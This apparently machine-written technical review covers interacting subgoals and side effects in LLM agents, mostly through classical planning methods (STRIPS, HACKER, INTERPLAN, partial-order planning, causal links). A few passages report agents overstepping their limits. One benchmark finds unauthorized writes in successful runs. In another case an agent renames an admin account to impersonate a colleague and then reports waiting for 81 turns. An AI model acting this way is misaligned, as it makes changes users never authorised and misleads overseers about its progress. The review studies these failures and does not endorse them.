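# Interacting subgoals and unintended side effects in long-horizon language model agents

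## Agents, plans and side effects: the basic terms

A language model agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps by calling tools and reading the results. People use such agents to write software, answer customers and analyse data, and this use is growing quickly. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate that spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion a year by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

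Most jobs worth handing to an agent have several subgoals, which are conditions that must become true either as part of the whole goal or on the way to it. An agent that can achieve each subgoal separately may still undo one while achieving another, or damage something that nobody told it to protect. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal, have studied both problems since the 1970s. They have studied the first much more than the second, and have exact methods for some versions of each.

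### The agent loop

Definitions of "agent" used to vary a good deal. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition that a large language model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either replies to the user or calls a tool, for instance by issuing a command that lists the files in a folder. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message to the user and requests no more tools. When the text passes a set length, the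 harness replaces it with a condensed version.

Much of an agent's output is therefore not text addressed to anyone. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine, and that the closing message marks the end of the loop. The basic loop does not separately test whether the goal is met at that point.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model chooses the next step. If ordinary code fixes the order in advance, the system is a "workflow". There is a smaller disagreement about what counts as part of the agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, include only the model and its prompting, while Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also include the harness. The broader definition is more convenient for studying failures, because measuring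 how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness is still an open problem.

In classical planning, by contrast, a program writes the whole plan before any action is carried out. The standard example is STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed around 1970 for a wheeled robot called Shakey. STRIPS returned a plan only after proving that each action would be possible when its turn came and that the goal would hold at the end, provided that the actions worked as described.

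Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that the state after a step often differed from the one the planner expected, so the group added a program to monitor execution. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes a scenario in which the robot Shakey has to push three boxes together. Shakey bumps into a box missing from its model and tries the move again. It skips one push because two of the boxes turn out to be touching already. When it meets a closed door, the monitor calls the planner to find a detour.

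The plan-first robot also had a feedback loop. For each point in the plan, it had a computed list of the facts that the remaining steps needed, and the monitor checked its current model of the world against that list. In the language model loop, a tool result is simply added to the text. If the result shows that a condition needed ten steps later has just become false, the language model has to detect this itself.

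Many systems combine the two approaches. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the step-by-step design, ReAct (short for "reason and act"), as the predominant one. It also describes "plan and execute" designs, in which a model first splits the task into subtasks and then runs a ReAct-style loop on each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual trade-off, which is that the loop adapts to each result but is short-sighted, while the plan is cheaper to run but may become invalid once an early step fails. Codex also gives its model a tool for updating a task plan. Such plans are text written by a language model, with no proof that step seven will leave the result of step three unchanged.

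### A planning problem in STRIPS form

A proof like that needs a description of what each action does. In the version of STRIPS notation that Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, use, a planning problem is a tuple $\langle F, I, A, G \rangle$:

- $F$ is a finite set of facts, each of which can be true or false.
- $I \subseteq F$ is the initial state, the facts that are true at the start.
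- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $G \subseteq F$ is the goal, the facts that must be true at the end.

A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment, and every fact outside the set is false. Each action $a$ has three lists. $\mathrm{Pre}(a)$ contains its preconditions, the facts that must hold for the action to be possible. $\mathrm{Add}(a)$ contains the facts it makes true and $\mathrm{Del}(a)$ the facts it makes false; together these are its effects. Performing $a$ in state $s$ gives the new state

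$$\delta(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a) \quad \text{if } \mathrm{Pre}(a) \subseteq s.$$

If a precondition is missing from $s$, the action cannot happen.

Take a robot and a box, both at location a, in a room with a lamp on. The state has three facts: {robot at a, box at a, lamp on}. The goal is {box at b}. The robot has one action, pushing the box from a to b, a simplified form of an example in Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*:

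| List | Facts |
| --- | --- |
| Pre | robot at a, box at a |
| Del | robot at a, box at a |
| Add | robot at b, box at b |

Both preconditions are in the state, so the push is possible. Removing the delete list leaves {lamp on}. Putting in the add list gives {lamp on, robot at b, box at b}. That set contains the goal, so this single action is a complete plan.

The lamp stays on because it appears in neither the add list nor the delete list. Nilsson and Fikes chose this convention on purpose. Cordell Green's earlier system needed explicit axioms for the relations that an action doesn't change, such as the positions of objects when the robot moves, and proving these relations again after every step was tedious. But if the box drags the lamp's cord out of the wall and nobody put "lamp on" in the delete list, the planner will still predict that the lamp is on. A planner can account only for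 the effects in its action descriptions, and Klassen and colleagues observe that hand-written planning domains often lack even the symbols to represent many side effects.

### Side effects, and four cases to keep apart

Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as a change to the state that a plan causes but the goal does not explicitly call for. By that definition, the push has three side effects: the robot is now at b, the robot is no longer at a, and the box is no longer at a. The goal makes the last change unavoidable, since a box cannot be in two places, and presumably nobody minds the other two.

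A side effect can help other people reach their goals, put those goals out of reach, or do both to different people. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot that still has a screwdriver after finishing its task, which may suit the robot but is bad for everyone else who needs the screwdriver. Whether a side effect counts as damage depends on who else uses the environment and for what, and formal measures of side effects are designed to capture some of this.

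Four cases are easy to run together:

- *An undone subgoal that makes the task fail.* A user asks an agent to get a test suite passing on an offline machine and to free some disk space. The agent gets the tests to pass, then deletes a downloaded package that they depend on. It cannot download the package again, and the run ends with the tests broken.
- *An undone subgoal that the agent redoes at a cost.* Three blocks lie on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Teaching slides from UMBC, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, show a plan that puts A on B first, has to take A off again to move B onto C, and then puts A back. It takes eight actions. Starting with B, as another set of slides from UMBC does, takes four.
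- *Damage to something outside the goal.* A robot breaks a vase that nobody explicitly told it not to break.
- *A write the user did not authorize.* A user asks an agent to cancel one occurrence of a recurring meeting. The agent cancels it, and cancels the whole series as well.

Testing the goal at the end of the run catches only the broken test suite. The two block plans finish in the same state, so comparing the start with the end doesn't distinguish them either; only the number of steps reveals the waste. Four extra moves hardly matter with blocks, but when an agent works on a live database, the harm may come entirely from the period when a condition was false, even if it is true again by the end.

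Damage and unauthorized writes overlap, but either can occur alone. The robot had permission to move about the room, but it broke the vase. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, includes a request to reply to a customer's email about an outage. An agent that also comments on the linked internal ticket has gone beyond the request, though its colleagues might well find the comment useful. The benchmark measures unauthorized writes as the set of writes the agent made minus those the task permitted, without rating how bad each one was.

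Wang and colleagues build the same distinction into their description of a task, which consists of a goal, a set of invariants (conditions that must hold throughout), a set of authorized actions and a budget. Completion requires only that the goal is true at the end, while policy-compliant completion also requires that every action was authorized and that the invariants held wherever they applied.

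Agents can complete a task and still make changes they were not authorized to make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports 2,211 runs by eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs contained an unauthorized write. The 12.8% figure includes runs on 45 of the 201 tasks where the request is deliberately ambiguous and the agent should ask the user. These tasks have no goal condition, so every run on them counts as successful, whatever the agent does. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorized write, and an evaluator who checked only the goal would have passed every one of those runs.

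### What makes a task long-horizon

Researchers expect these problems to get worse on long tasks, but they disagree about what "long" means. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that no single definition fits every domain. Chen and colleagues measure length by the number of sequential decisions or actions a task requires. They distinguish this from long context (how much text a model can attend to at once) and long-term memory (whether information survives from one step or session to a later one). Wang and colleagues reject any single step count and call a task long-horizon if success depends on the agent remembering the state of things, keeping dependent steps consistent, or recovering from errors over many interactions.

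For interacting subgoals, the useful definition of a long-horizon task is based on how its steps depend on one another, not on how many there are. An agent that sends a hundred unrelated reminders takes many steps, but no reminder can undo another, whereas five edits to one shared configuration file can easily conflict. The observed length of a run is also a poor guide because failures lengthen it. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

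The evaluation group METR publishes a better-known measure for AI models, the "50% time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for software tasks that the AI solves with 50% probability. Even a large increase in a model's time horizon does not show how densely the steps of those tasks depend on one another.

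### The question, and the evidence for it

In the planning account of interacting subgoals, trouble comes from effects that nobody tracked, when one step undoes a condition that another step or another person still needs. This may explain the failures and side effects of today's agents, or other causes may explain more. If the planning account is mostly right, software that records such conditions should prevent a large share of the harm. The other causes call for different remedies.

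Ambiguity in the task is one competing explanation for side effects. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorized writes in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks and in 8.4% on the rest. If an agent guesses which of two emails the user meant, tracking the effects of its actions won't solve the problem, because it should have asked the user first.

An agent can also fail because errors accumulate, even if no subgoal interferes with another. If it gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99, independently and with no chance to recover, it completes the task with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

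Other failures come from bad decisions. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose task is to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renames its account "Alex Turner". It sends its question to a different colleague and spends the remaining 81 turns reporting that it is waiting for a reply. The renaming is an unauthorized write and a lasting side effect, because the agent never restores the name. The task also fails, but it is hard to read this as one subgoal undoing another, because the agent never achieved any of them.

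The report first reviews planning research, which shows how achieving one subgoal can undo another. Planners prevent this by recording which step relies on which condition (a causal link) and which other step could break that condition (a threat). The research also covers how planners limit damage outside the goal. It yields predictions about language model agents, and formally specified planning problems test these most cleanly because the experimenter knows every effect of every action. The report then reviews benchmarks that count unauthorized writes in office tools, studies of coding agents that break working software, records of failed runs and incidents in deployment, and trials of safeguards. All of this evidence concerns harm that agents do while carrying out benign requests, rather than misuse or attacks by third parties.

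## How achieving one subgoal can undo another

When a goal had several parts, STRIPS planned for one part at a time, in the order the user listed them, and joined the resulting action sequences end to end. Researchers call this the linear assumption. It greatly reduces search, because of the 184,756 ways to interleave two ten-step sequences, it leaves only two, one for each order. But as Tate argued in *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver* (1975), a University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, the assumption also rules out the solutions to some very small problems. The best-known example, the Sussman anomaly, has three blocks.

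### The three-block problem

Block C is on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is A on B and B on C. In Tate's version the robot has two actions:

- *Clear x* takes every block off the top of x and puts those blocks in free space. It is always possible.
- *Put x on y* requires both x and y to have clear tops. Afterwards y no longer has a clear top, but the block that x stood on before (if there was one) does.

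Suppose the planner starts with the subgoal of putting A on B. It moves C off A and then puts A on B. The next subgoal is to put B on C, but the planner can't move B while A is on top of it, so it has to take A off again.

Putting B on C first takes only one action because both blocks are already clear, but it leaves A at the bottom of a stack, under C and B. To put A on B, the robot must then clear A, which requires taking B off C.

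STRIPS started with A on B and produced this plan:

| Step | Action | A on B | B on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Clear A | no | no |
| 2 | Put A on B | yes | no |
| 3 | Clear B | no | no |
| 4 | Put B on C | no | yes |
| 5 | Put A on B | yes | yes |

After step 3 all three blocks are separate, as they were after step 1, so steps 2 and 3 achieve nothing. STRIPS did not prevent this because it kept its goals in a stack and tested only the top one. While it worked on putting B on C, it did not check whether A was still on B. It detected that A was no longer on B only when it returned to the whole goal, and it then put A on B again. Starting with B on C gives an even longer plan of six actions.

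The waste doesn't depend on the details of these actions. *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans* (Nau, 1993) uses a version in which the robot moves one block at a time, and gives a five-move plan that earlier planners could find. The plan puts B on C, takes B off, moves C to the table, puts B back on C and puts A on B.

The shortest plan in Tate's version clears A, puts B on C, and then puts A on B. The planner has to start on the subgoal of putting A on B by clearing A, then put B on C before returning to finish the first subgoal. STRIPS could not produce this plan because it could reorder whole subgoals but not interleave their steps.

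### HACKER and protected goals

Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* describes HACKER, a program that wrote small programs for a simulated robot hand and stored them in a library. HACKER tested each new program in simulation and patched the bugs that appeared. It used a mechanism called protection to catch bugs in which achieving one subgoal undid another.

Every time HACKER achieved a goal, it recorded the goal as protected. According to Tate, each part of the overall goal stayed protected until all the other parts were also true, while a precondition stayed protected only until the robot performed the action that required it. If an action made a protected condition false, HACKER registered a protection violation.

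Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report*, works through the easier version from the UMBC slides, in which all three blocks start on the table. HACKER's first program also puts A on B first, and protects that fact. Moving A anywhere else to free B would violate that protection, so HACKER searches the steps that led to the error for a choice it could have made differently. No other way of putting B on C will help, because B cannot move without a clear top. But the restriction on moving A exists only because the program achieved A on B first, so HACKER swaps the two subgoals, which fixes the bug. Sussman had not yet coded this debugging step when the progress report appeared, but Tate describes the same mechanism in the finished program.

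When C starts on A, swapping the order of the subgoals fails. HACKER's first attempt violates the protection on "A on B", so it reverses the order and puts B on C first. It then has to clear A, which violates the protection on "B on C". After both orders fail, HACKER allows the violation and produces the same five-action plan as STRIPS.

HACKER could detect the interaction but could repair it only by swapping subgoals at the same level. The step that needed to come first, clearing A, was a precondition of one of those subgoals, one level down.

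Another interaction in the progress report needs a different repair. The goal is to put both A and B directly on C, which has room for both only if neither is in the middle. By default the hand puts A in the middle, so HACKER pushes A aside to make room. HACKER also keeps a record of every move, from which it finds that it moved A twice in a row. It then changes the first action to put A near the edge of C. This repair changes how the robot achieves one of the subgoals but keeps their order the same.

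### Moving a single step

Tate's contribution was to use the details of a violation to decide what to try next. Tate, in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, defines the holding period of a goal as the time for which it must remain true once the planner has achieved it. Suppose a planner achieves $G_1$ and starts on $G_2$. The action for $G_2$ has a precondition $P$, and achieving $P$ makes $G_1$ false during its holding period. There are two ways to put the conflicting conditions in the opposite order:

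- Achieve all of $G_2$ before $G_1$, as HACKER did.
- Achieve $P$ immediately before $G_1$, and leave the rest of $G_2$ until afterwards.

Tate calls the second option promoting the precondition. Moving $P$ even earlier would also reverse the conflict, but $P$ would then move past other goals and might interfere with them. If $G_1$ and $P$ still conflict after the promotion, this approach cannot solve the problem.

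Tate built the method into a planner called INTERPLAN, which solved the three-block problem on its third attempt:

1. It tried A on B, then B on C. Clearing B broke A on B. Promoting "B is clear" would have changed nothing, because B was clear at the start, so INTERPLAN reversed the subgoals.
2. It tried B on C, then A on B. Clearing A broke B on C. INTERPLAN had already used the reversal, so it promoted "A is clear".
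3. It cleared A, put B on C and put A on B, with no violation.

INTERPLAN took 2.1 seconds for this on Edinburgh's DEC-10 computer. WARPLAN, a planner by David Warren that inserted new actions into an existing plan, took 8.0 seconds on the same machine. On a five-block problem, INTERPLAN took 7.0 seconds and WARPLAN took 40. The two programs were written in different languages, so the times are only weak evidence about the methods.

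When INTERPLAN changed the order of its goals, it planned the actions again from scratch, even if most of them turned out the same. But planning again allowed it to choose different actions, as in a problem that Tate takes from Warren. A robot is in one room with a box, and the goal is for the robot to be in the next room and beside the box. Walking through the door achieves the first part but leaves the box behind, and going back for it undoes that part. INTERPLAN promoted the condition that the box is in the next room, and achieved it by having the robot shunt the box through the door, which took the robot through as well. Rearranging the steps of a plan in which the robot walked through the door would not have produced this solution.

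### Leaving the order open, or changing the plan

*The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) represents a plan as a partial ordering, in which some steps must come before others and the order of the rest is still open. Earl Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, started with its subgoals on parallel branches and added ordering constraints only when it detected a conflict.

On the three-block problem, NOAH starts with "put A on B" and "put B on C" in parallel branches. It builds a table of the conditions that one step makes true and another makes false. Putting A on B covers B's top, which must be clear for B to move, so B has to move first. NOAH then adds a step that takes C off A. Putting B on C would cover C's top, which must be clear for C to move, so C has to move before B. These two constraints give the three-action plan without the planner having to try a wrong order.

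Tate found a gap in this method. If one step would destroy a condition that another step needs, the planner can put the destructive step either after the step that needs the condition or before the condition is established. NOAH considered only the first option. A later planner, NONLIN, corrected this (Tate, 1983). Planners that record causal links, which the next section explains, solve the three-block problem by adding ordering constraints in much the same way.

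*Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (Waldinger, 1981) describes a strategy of writing a plan for one goal and then modifying it to achieve the other goal too. Tate's thesis discusses an earlier form of this strategy. The plan for getting A on B is to clear A and then put A on B. "Put B on C" does not work at the end of this plan, because A is on B by then, but it does work between the two steps. If the planner instead starts with the plan for B on C, which is a single action, it can add "clear A" before it and "put A on B" after it. Both routes lead to the same three-action plan.

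### When some order works

Richard Korf later named the property that the linear assumption depends on. A set of subgoals is *serializable* if the planner can achieve them in some order without violating those it has already achieved. Anthony Barrett and Daniel Weld then distinguished *trivially serializable* subgoals, for which every order works, from *laboriously serializable* ones, for which some order works but many others don't. With laboriously serializable subgoals, a planner without guidance is likely to pick a bad order and have to start again.

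Bundy's lecture slides, *Partial Order Planning*, give an example that fits the trivial case. Four blocks are on a table, and the goal is to put A on B and C on D. Neither move affects the other, so either can come first.

A tall tower is laboriously serializable. With ten blocks on the table, building the tower involves nine subgoals, each of which puts one block on the next. The robot cannot move a block that has another on top of it, so each subgoal has to wait for the one below. Out of $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders, only the one from the bottom up avoids undoing anything. Anyone who knows about towers can easily find that order, but a planner given only a list of the nine subgoals has no information that favors it.

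In the Sussman anomaly, neither order worked for STRIPS or HACKER, so the subgoals were not serializable for those planners. The three-action plan achieves B on C first and A on B second, and it never undoes either, but it begins by clearing A, which is not needed to put B on C. A planner that takes only the steps needed for its current subgoal will put B on C immediately and trap A underneath. Waldinger's strategy lets a planner start with either subgoal, so for that planner the subgoals are trivially serializable.

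Whether the subgoals conflict also depends on the available actions. If the robot could lift B with A on top of it, it could clear A, put A on B, and then put the pair on C. Even a planner that finishes each subgoal before starting the next could then succeed by putting A on B first.

Nau reports complexity results showing that the difficulty of planning depends on what the actions can do. The results concern problems in which, as in the STRIPS form, each fact is either true or false. If actions can make facts false, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in that class. If no action makes a fact false or requires a fact to be false, achieving one subgoal cannot interfere with achieving another. The planner can then plan for each subgoal separately and determine whether a plan exists in polynomial time, meaning that the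 time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Dividing a goal into parts and planning for each separately is safe only if the parts do not interact. Whether they interact depends on the domain and the available actions as well as the planner, so a planner's success on one set of subgoals is weak evidence of how it will do on another set of the same size.

### Interactions that help

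Achieving one subgoal can also make another easier, which Nau calls an enabling-condition interaction. If A is on C, and the goal is to have A on B and C on D, then moving A to B also clears C, which has to happen before C can be moved. The harmful kind is a deleted-condition interaction, in which achieving one condition removes another that the planner will need later.

Nau gives another example, based on one by Robert Wilensky, in which a man lives two miles from both a bakery and a dairy, which are a mile apart. Making separate trips for bread and milk means walking eight miles, while a single trip to both shops is five. Someone who plans the two errands separately gets a correct plan but walks three miles more than necessary.

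Finding the best combination of actions can be harder than keeping actions from undoing each other's effects. Even when no action makes a fact false, deciding whether a plan exists within a given number of steps is NP-complete, because one action may serve several subgoals and the planner has to compare combinations of actions.

Nau reports a proof that finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard because of deadlocks, in which blocks stand in each other's way, and not because of interactions like the Sussman anomaly. For instance, block A may have to move to a stack that block D is blocking, while D has to move to the stack that A is blocking, so one of them has to go to the table temporarily. If each block also belongs to other deadlocks, moving one may resolve more of them than moving the other, and it is hard to tell which choice is better overall. Without deadlocks, a simple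 method easily finds the shortest plan, even if there are harmful interactions.

The Sussman anomaly is a small problem by the standards of later planning research. Nau remarks that it would matter only to someone who cared how good the plan was, since the five-action plan reaches the goal.

### Undoing that cannot be repaired

A robot working with blocks can always rebuild what it took apart. Tate points out in the 1974 note *Interacting Goals in Problem Solving* that STRIPS could get by with repeating its work only because the interactions between its subgoals did not destroy information the planner still needed.

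Swapping the values of two computer registers is a simple case of subgoals interfering with each other. Suppose register 1 holds 3 and register 2 holds 7. Copying register 2 into register 1 achieves half of the goal but overwrites the only copy of the 3. Starting with the other register destroys the 7 instead, and repeating the steps can't recover the lost value. The planner has to save one of the values in a third register first, even though that step achieves neither half of the goal by itself.

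A harder case is the Keys and Boxes problem, which Donald Michie devised as a test for robot planners. The robot cannot sense anything. Its goal is to get a red object outside, and there are red objects by the door. To go out, the robot needs a key at the door. One of two boxes contains only keys, but the robot does not know which. When it picks things up, it takes an unknown selection of the objects in one place.

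The obvious plan is to bring objects from both boxes to the door, which guarantees that there is a key among them. But this mixes the red objects with the others, so the robot can no longer be sure of picking up a red one. Every object is still there, but the robot no longer knows that everything at the door is red, and it has no action that would restore this knowledge.

The solution has sixteen actions. The robot first takes some of the red objects to a table, then brings objects from each box to the door, and finally collects the red objects from the table and carries them out. In Tate's hand simulation, INTERPLAN followed the obvious plan until it ran into a loop while trying to get hold of a red object. It then moved the trip to the table to the start of the plan. It could still change the order because it was only planning, and no robot had yet mixed the piles.

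## How planners detect threats and protect conditions

NOAH could detect conflicts between steps before deciding their order. Later planners also use causal links to record which step relies on which. Tate introduced these links in NONLIN in 1977.

### Causal links and threats

A causal link consists of a producer $A_p$, a condition $Q$ and a consumer $A_c$:

$$A_p \xrightarrow{\;Q\;} A_c$$

The producer $A_p$ makes $Q$ true, and the consumer $A_c$ has $Q$ as a precondition. Another step $A_t$ threatens the link if it deletes $Q$ and the plan's ordering constraints still allow $A_p < A_t < A_c$. Deleting $Q$ before the producer acts is harmless because the producer makes it true again. Deleting it after the consumer acts doesn't affect this link either, although another link may require $Q$ for longer.

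Wu's *Threat-Removal Strategies for Partial-Order Planning* uses the example of changing a flat tire. The driver can loosen the lug nuts only while the car is on the ground. The car starts on the ground, so the plan contains a link for that condition from the initial state to the step "loosen the nuts". Jacking up the car makes the condition false, so it threatens the link until the planner decides which of the two steps comes first. Lowering the car likewise threatens the condition "car lifted", which must last from jacking up the car until the driver has removed the flat tire. The planner can detect both threats from the action descriptions alone.

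There are four ways to repair a threat:

- *Demotion* places the threatening step before the producer.
- *Promotion* places the threatening step after the consumer. (Tate's INTERPLAN used the same word for moving a precondition earlier.)
- *Separation* keeps two variables distinct. If a step puts a block on some block $y$ that the planner has not chosen yet, it threatens "B is clear" only if $y$ turns out to be B. The planner can add the constraint $y \neq B$.
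- *Confrontation* prevents an effect that occurs only under certain circumstances, by adding a subgoal that rules those circumstances out.

Promotion resolves both threats in the tire problem. The driver loosens the nuts before jacking up the car and removes the flat tire before lowering it.

Confrontation is useful when no ordering of the steps removes a threat. Suppose a briefcase at home contains a paycheck, and the goal is to have the briefcase at the office and the paycheck at home. The paycheck is already in the right place, so the planner adds a link that protects this condition from the start of the plan to the end. Moving the briefcase threatens the link because it also moves anything inside, and the move can't come before the start or after the end. The move affects the paycheck only if the paycheck is in the briefcase, so the planner adds the subgoal that the paycheck is not in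 the briefcase, and then a step that takes it out. UCPOP, which Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld described in 1992, can make this repair.

### The partial-order algorithm

A partial-order planner begins with two dummy steps. *Start* has no preconditions, and its effects are the initial state. *End* has no effects, and its preconditions are the goal. The planner also keeps a list of open conditions, which are preconditions that do not yet have a causal link. At first, the list contains only the conditions in the goal. The planner then repeats these steps:

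1. If the list is empty, return the plan.
2. Pick an open condition $Q$, which some step $A_c$ needs.
3. Choose a producer for $Q$. This can be a new step or one already in the plan, provided that it can come before $A_c$. Add the causal link and the constraint that the producer comes before $A_c$. If no step can produce $Q$, this attempt fails.
4. Remove $Q$ from the list. If the producer is new, add its preconditions.
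5. Look for threats to the new link, and for threats from the new step to older links. Repair each one by demotion or promotion. If neither is compatible with the existing constraints, this attempt fails.

After a failure, the planner returns to an earlier choice of producer or repair and tries another. It never needs to reconsider which condition it picked in step 2, because it must eventually deal with all of them. *The Partial Order Causal Link Search Space* (2019), a set of lecture slides from Linköping University, calls both open conditions and threats "flaws", and a plan without flaws is a solution.

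The three-block problem starts with C on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. In this run, each action moves one clear block onto the table or onto another clear block.

| Pass | Open condition | Causal link | Threat | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B on C | move B to C → end | none | |
| 2 | B clear | start → move B to C | none | |
| 3 | A on B | move A to B → end | moving A to B deletes "B clear", which the link from pass 2 protects | promotion: move A after B |
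| 4 | A clear | move C to table → move A to B | none | |
| 5 | C clear | start → move C to table | moving B to C deletes "C clear", which the new link protects | promotion: move B after C |

Demotion is impossible in both cases because no step can come before the start. Five open conditions remain: that C is clear when B moves, that B is clear when A moves, and that each of the three blocks is still in its original place when it moves. All five are true at the start, so the planner links them to the start step. Each condition is deleted only by the step that needs it, so these links are not threatened. The finished plan has ten links, and its constraints allow only one order: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B.

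The planner could have built the same plan if it had picked "A on B" first, because the order in which it picks conditions does not determine the order of the actions. The order of picking can still greatly affect how long the planner searches.

*Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning* argues that efficiency is the only significant difference between planners that leave the order of some steps open and planners that fix the full order. A partly ordered plan is more flexible to carry out, but a program can also produce one by removing unnecessary ordering constraints from a fully ordered plan.

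### What the guarantees assume

The algorithm is sound, meaning every plan it returns reaches the goal in any order the constraints allow. This is because each precondition has an earlier producer, and no step can delete the condition in between. The algorithm is also complete. If a plan exists, some series of choices leads to one, and a search that eventually tries every series will find it.

If no plan exists, the search may never stop. Chapman (1985) proves in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* that no program can always decide whether such a problem has a solution if the initial state may contain infinitely many facts. Soundness and completeness also do not limit how long the search takes.

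Both guarantees are relative to the description of the problem. For the plan to work in the world as well, several assumptions have to hold:

- The action descriptions include every relevant effect, and the actions always have those effects.
- The planner knows the initial state.
- Actions happen one at a time, and nothing else changes the world while the plan runs.

If someone borrows the jack halfway through a tire change, the planner has no step that it could have moved earlier or later.

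The first assumption, which failed in the case of the lamp cord, can also fail because an effect does not fit into add and delete lists. In an example that Chapman credits to David McAllester, three steps each put a block on D, which has room for two. Each step requires room for one block. No single step makes this condition false, since it leaves room for another block, but any two steps together leave no room for the third.

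A planner that looks for one threatening step at a time will miss this conflict. For quantities such as free space, Chapman suggests a different test, which uses a lower bound on the amount left. The bound is the amount available at some earlier point, minus everything that steps *possibly* in between could use, plus what steps *certainly* in between will supply. For each block going onto D, the other two steps might both come first, so the bound is $2 - 2 = 0$, less than the one space required. The test is quick, but Chapman notes that planning with such quantities is NP-complete.

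Chapman thought the usual way of describing actions was so restrictive that it made the planner "almost useless as a real-world planner". But if an action's effects can depend on the situation, deciding whether a condition is certain to hold in a partially ordered plan is NP-hard. Chapman concluded that efficient general planning with richer actions might be impossible.

UCPOP handles such effects without making that decision. It only has to add links and repairs that are sufficient to make the condition hold, and try other choices if these fail. This replaces a hard calculation for each plan with a search through more alternative plans.

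### Letting a later step restore a condition

Chapman set out to copy NOAH as one component of a larger problem solver. After four readings of Sacerdoti's description and three misconceived attempts, Chapman had a planner that worked, "but no idea why". Chapman then designed a simpler planner, TWEAK, and proved it correct.

TWEAK does not keep a permanent set of causal links. It uses what Chapman calls the modal truth criterion to test whether a condition is certain to hold. If the actions contain no variables, a condition $p$ is certain to hold just before step $s$ when both of these are true:

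- The initial state contains $p$, or some step that must come before $s$ makes $p$ true.
- For every step $C$ that deletes $p$ and might come before $s$, there is a step $W$ that must come between $C$ and $s$ and makes $p$ true again.

Chapman calls $C$ a clobberer and $W$ a white knight. In demotion, the original producer is the white knight. For a plan with $n$ steps, the criterion can be checked in time that grows as a fixed power of $n$, without examining each of the up to $n!$ possible orders of the steps. On the three-block problem, TWEAK makes the same two promotions as in the table above.

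By this criterion, a plan may delete a condition as long as a later step restores it in time. Suppose a robot has to carry a box through a door that is shut at the start and must be shut at the end. The robot may open the door, carry the box through and shut the door again. A planner that protects every link can also find this plan, but it has to link "door shut" at the end to the step that shuts the door, because opening the door would threaten a link from the start. Protecting causal links therefore still allows a condition to be false while no step needs it.

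The planners differ more in what they do when a new step breaks a condition they have already handled. A planner that protects its links has to repair the threat or abandon the attempt. TWEAK can let the new step delete the condition, find later that the condition no longer passes the test, and choose a producer for it again. Chapman called adding a separate white knight as a repair "pretty useless" because the planner could usually treat that step as a new producer instead, and his program never used this repair.

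A planner that keeps returning to conditions it has already achieved may never stop. Kambhampati, Knoblock and Yang (1995), in *Planning as refinement search*, give an example in which a step needs both $Q$ and $R$. One action makes $Q$ true and $R$ false, and another makes $R$ true and $Q$ false. If neither condition holds at the start, no plan exists. The planner TWEAK adds the first action to get $Q$, then the second to get $R$, which deletes $Q$, so it adds the first action again.

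With protected links, the contradiction appears as soon as both actions are in the plan. Both must come before the step that needs $Q$ and $R$. The action that produces $R$ must come before the one that produces $Q$ to keep $Q$ true, but after it to keep $R$ true. No order satisfies both constraints, so the attempt fails.

### Protecting against all threats, some or none

McAllester and Rosenblatt (1991), in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, simplified NONLIN into a planner that others named SNLP. They also modified it so that it never examines the same plan or partial plan more than once, a property they call systematicity.

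SNLP protects links even against steps that do no damage. A *negative threat* is a step between a link's producer and consumer that deletes the link's condition. A *positive threat* is a step in the same interval that makes the condition true again when it is already true. Positive threats cannot break a plan, but ruling them out ensures that each link's producer is the last step before the consumer that makes the condition true. Any given sequence of actions then fits only one set of links, so it can appear in only one branch of the search.

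Knoblock and Yang (1994), in *Evaluating the Trade-offs in Partial-Order Planning Algorithms*, tested whether this extra protection is worth its cost. They compared SNLP with versions of NONLIN and TWEAK that they had made by modifying the SNLP program, so the comparison mostly isolates the protection strategies:

| Planner | Negative threats | Positive threats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TWEAK | repairs those to the newest link, then stops protecting it | ignores |
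| NONLIN | repairs all | ignores |
| SNLP | repairs all | repairs all |

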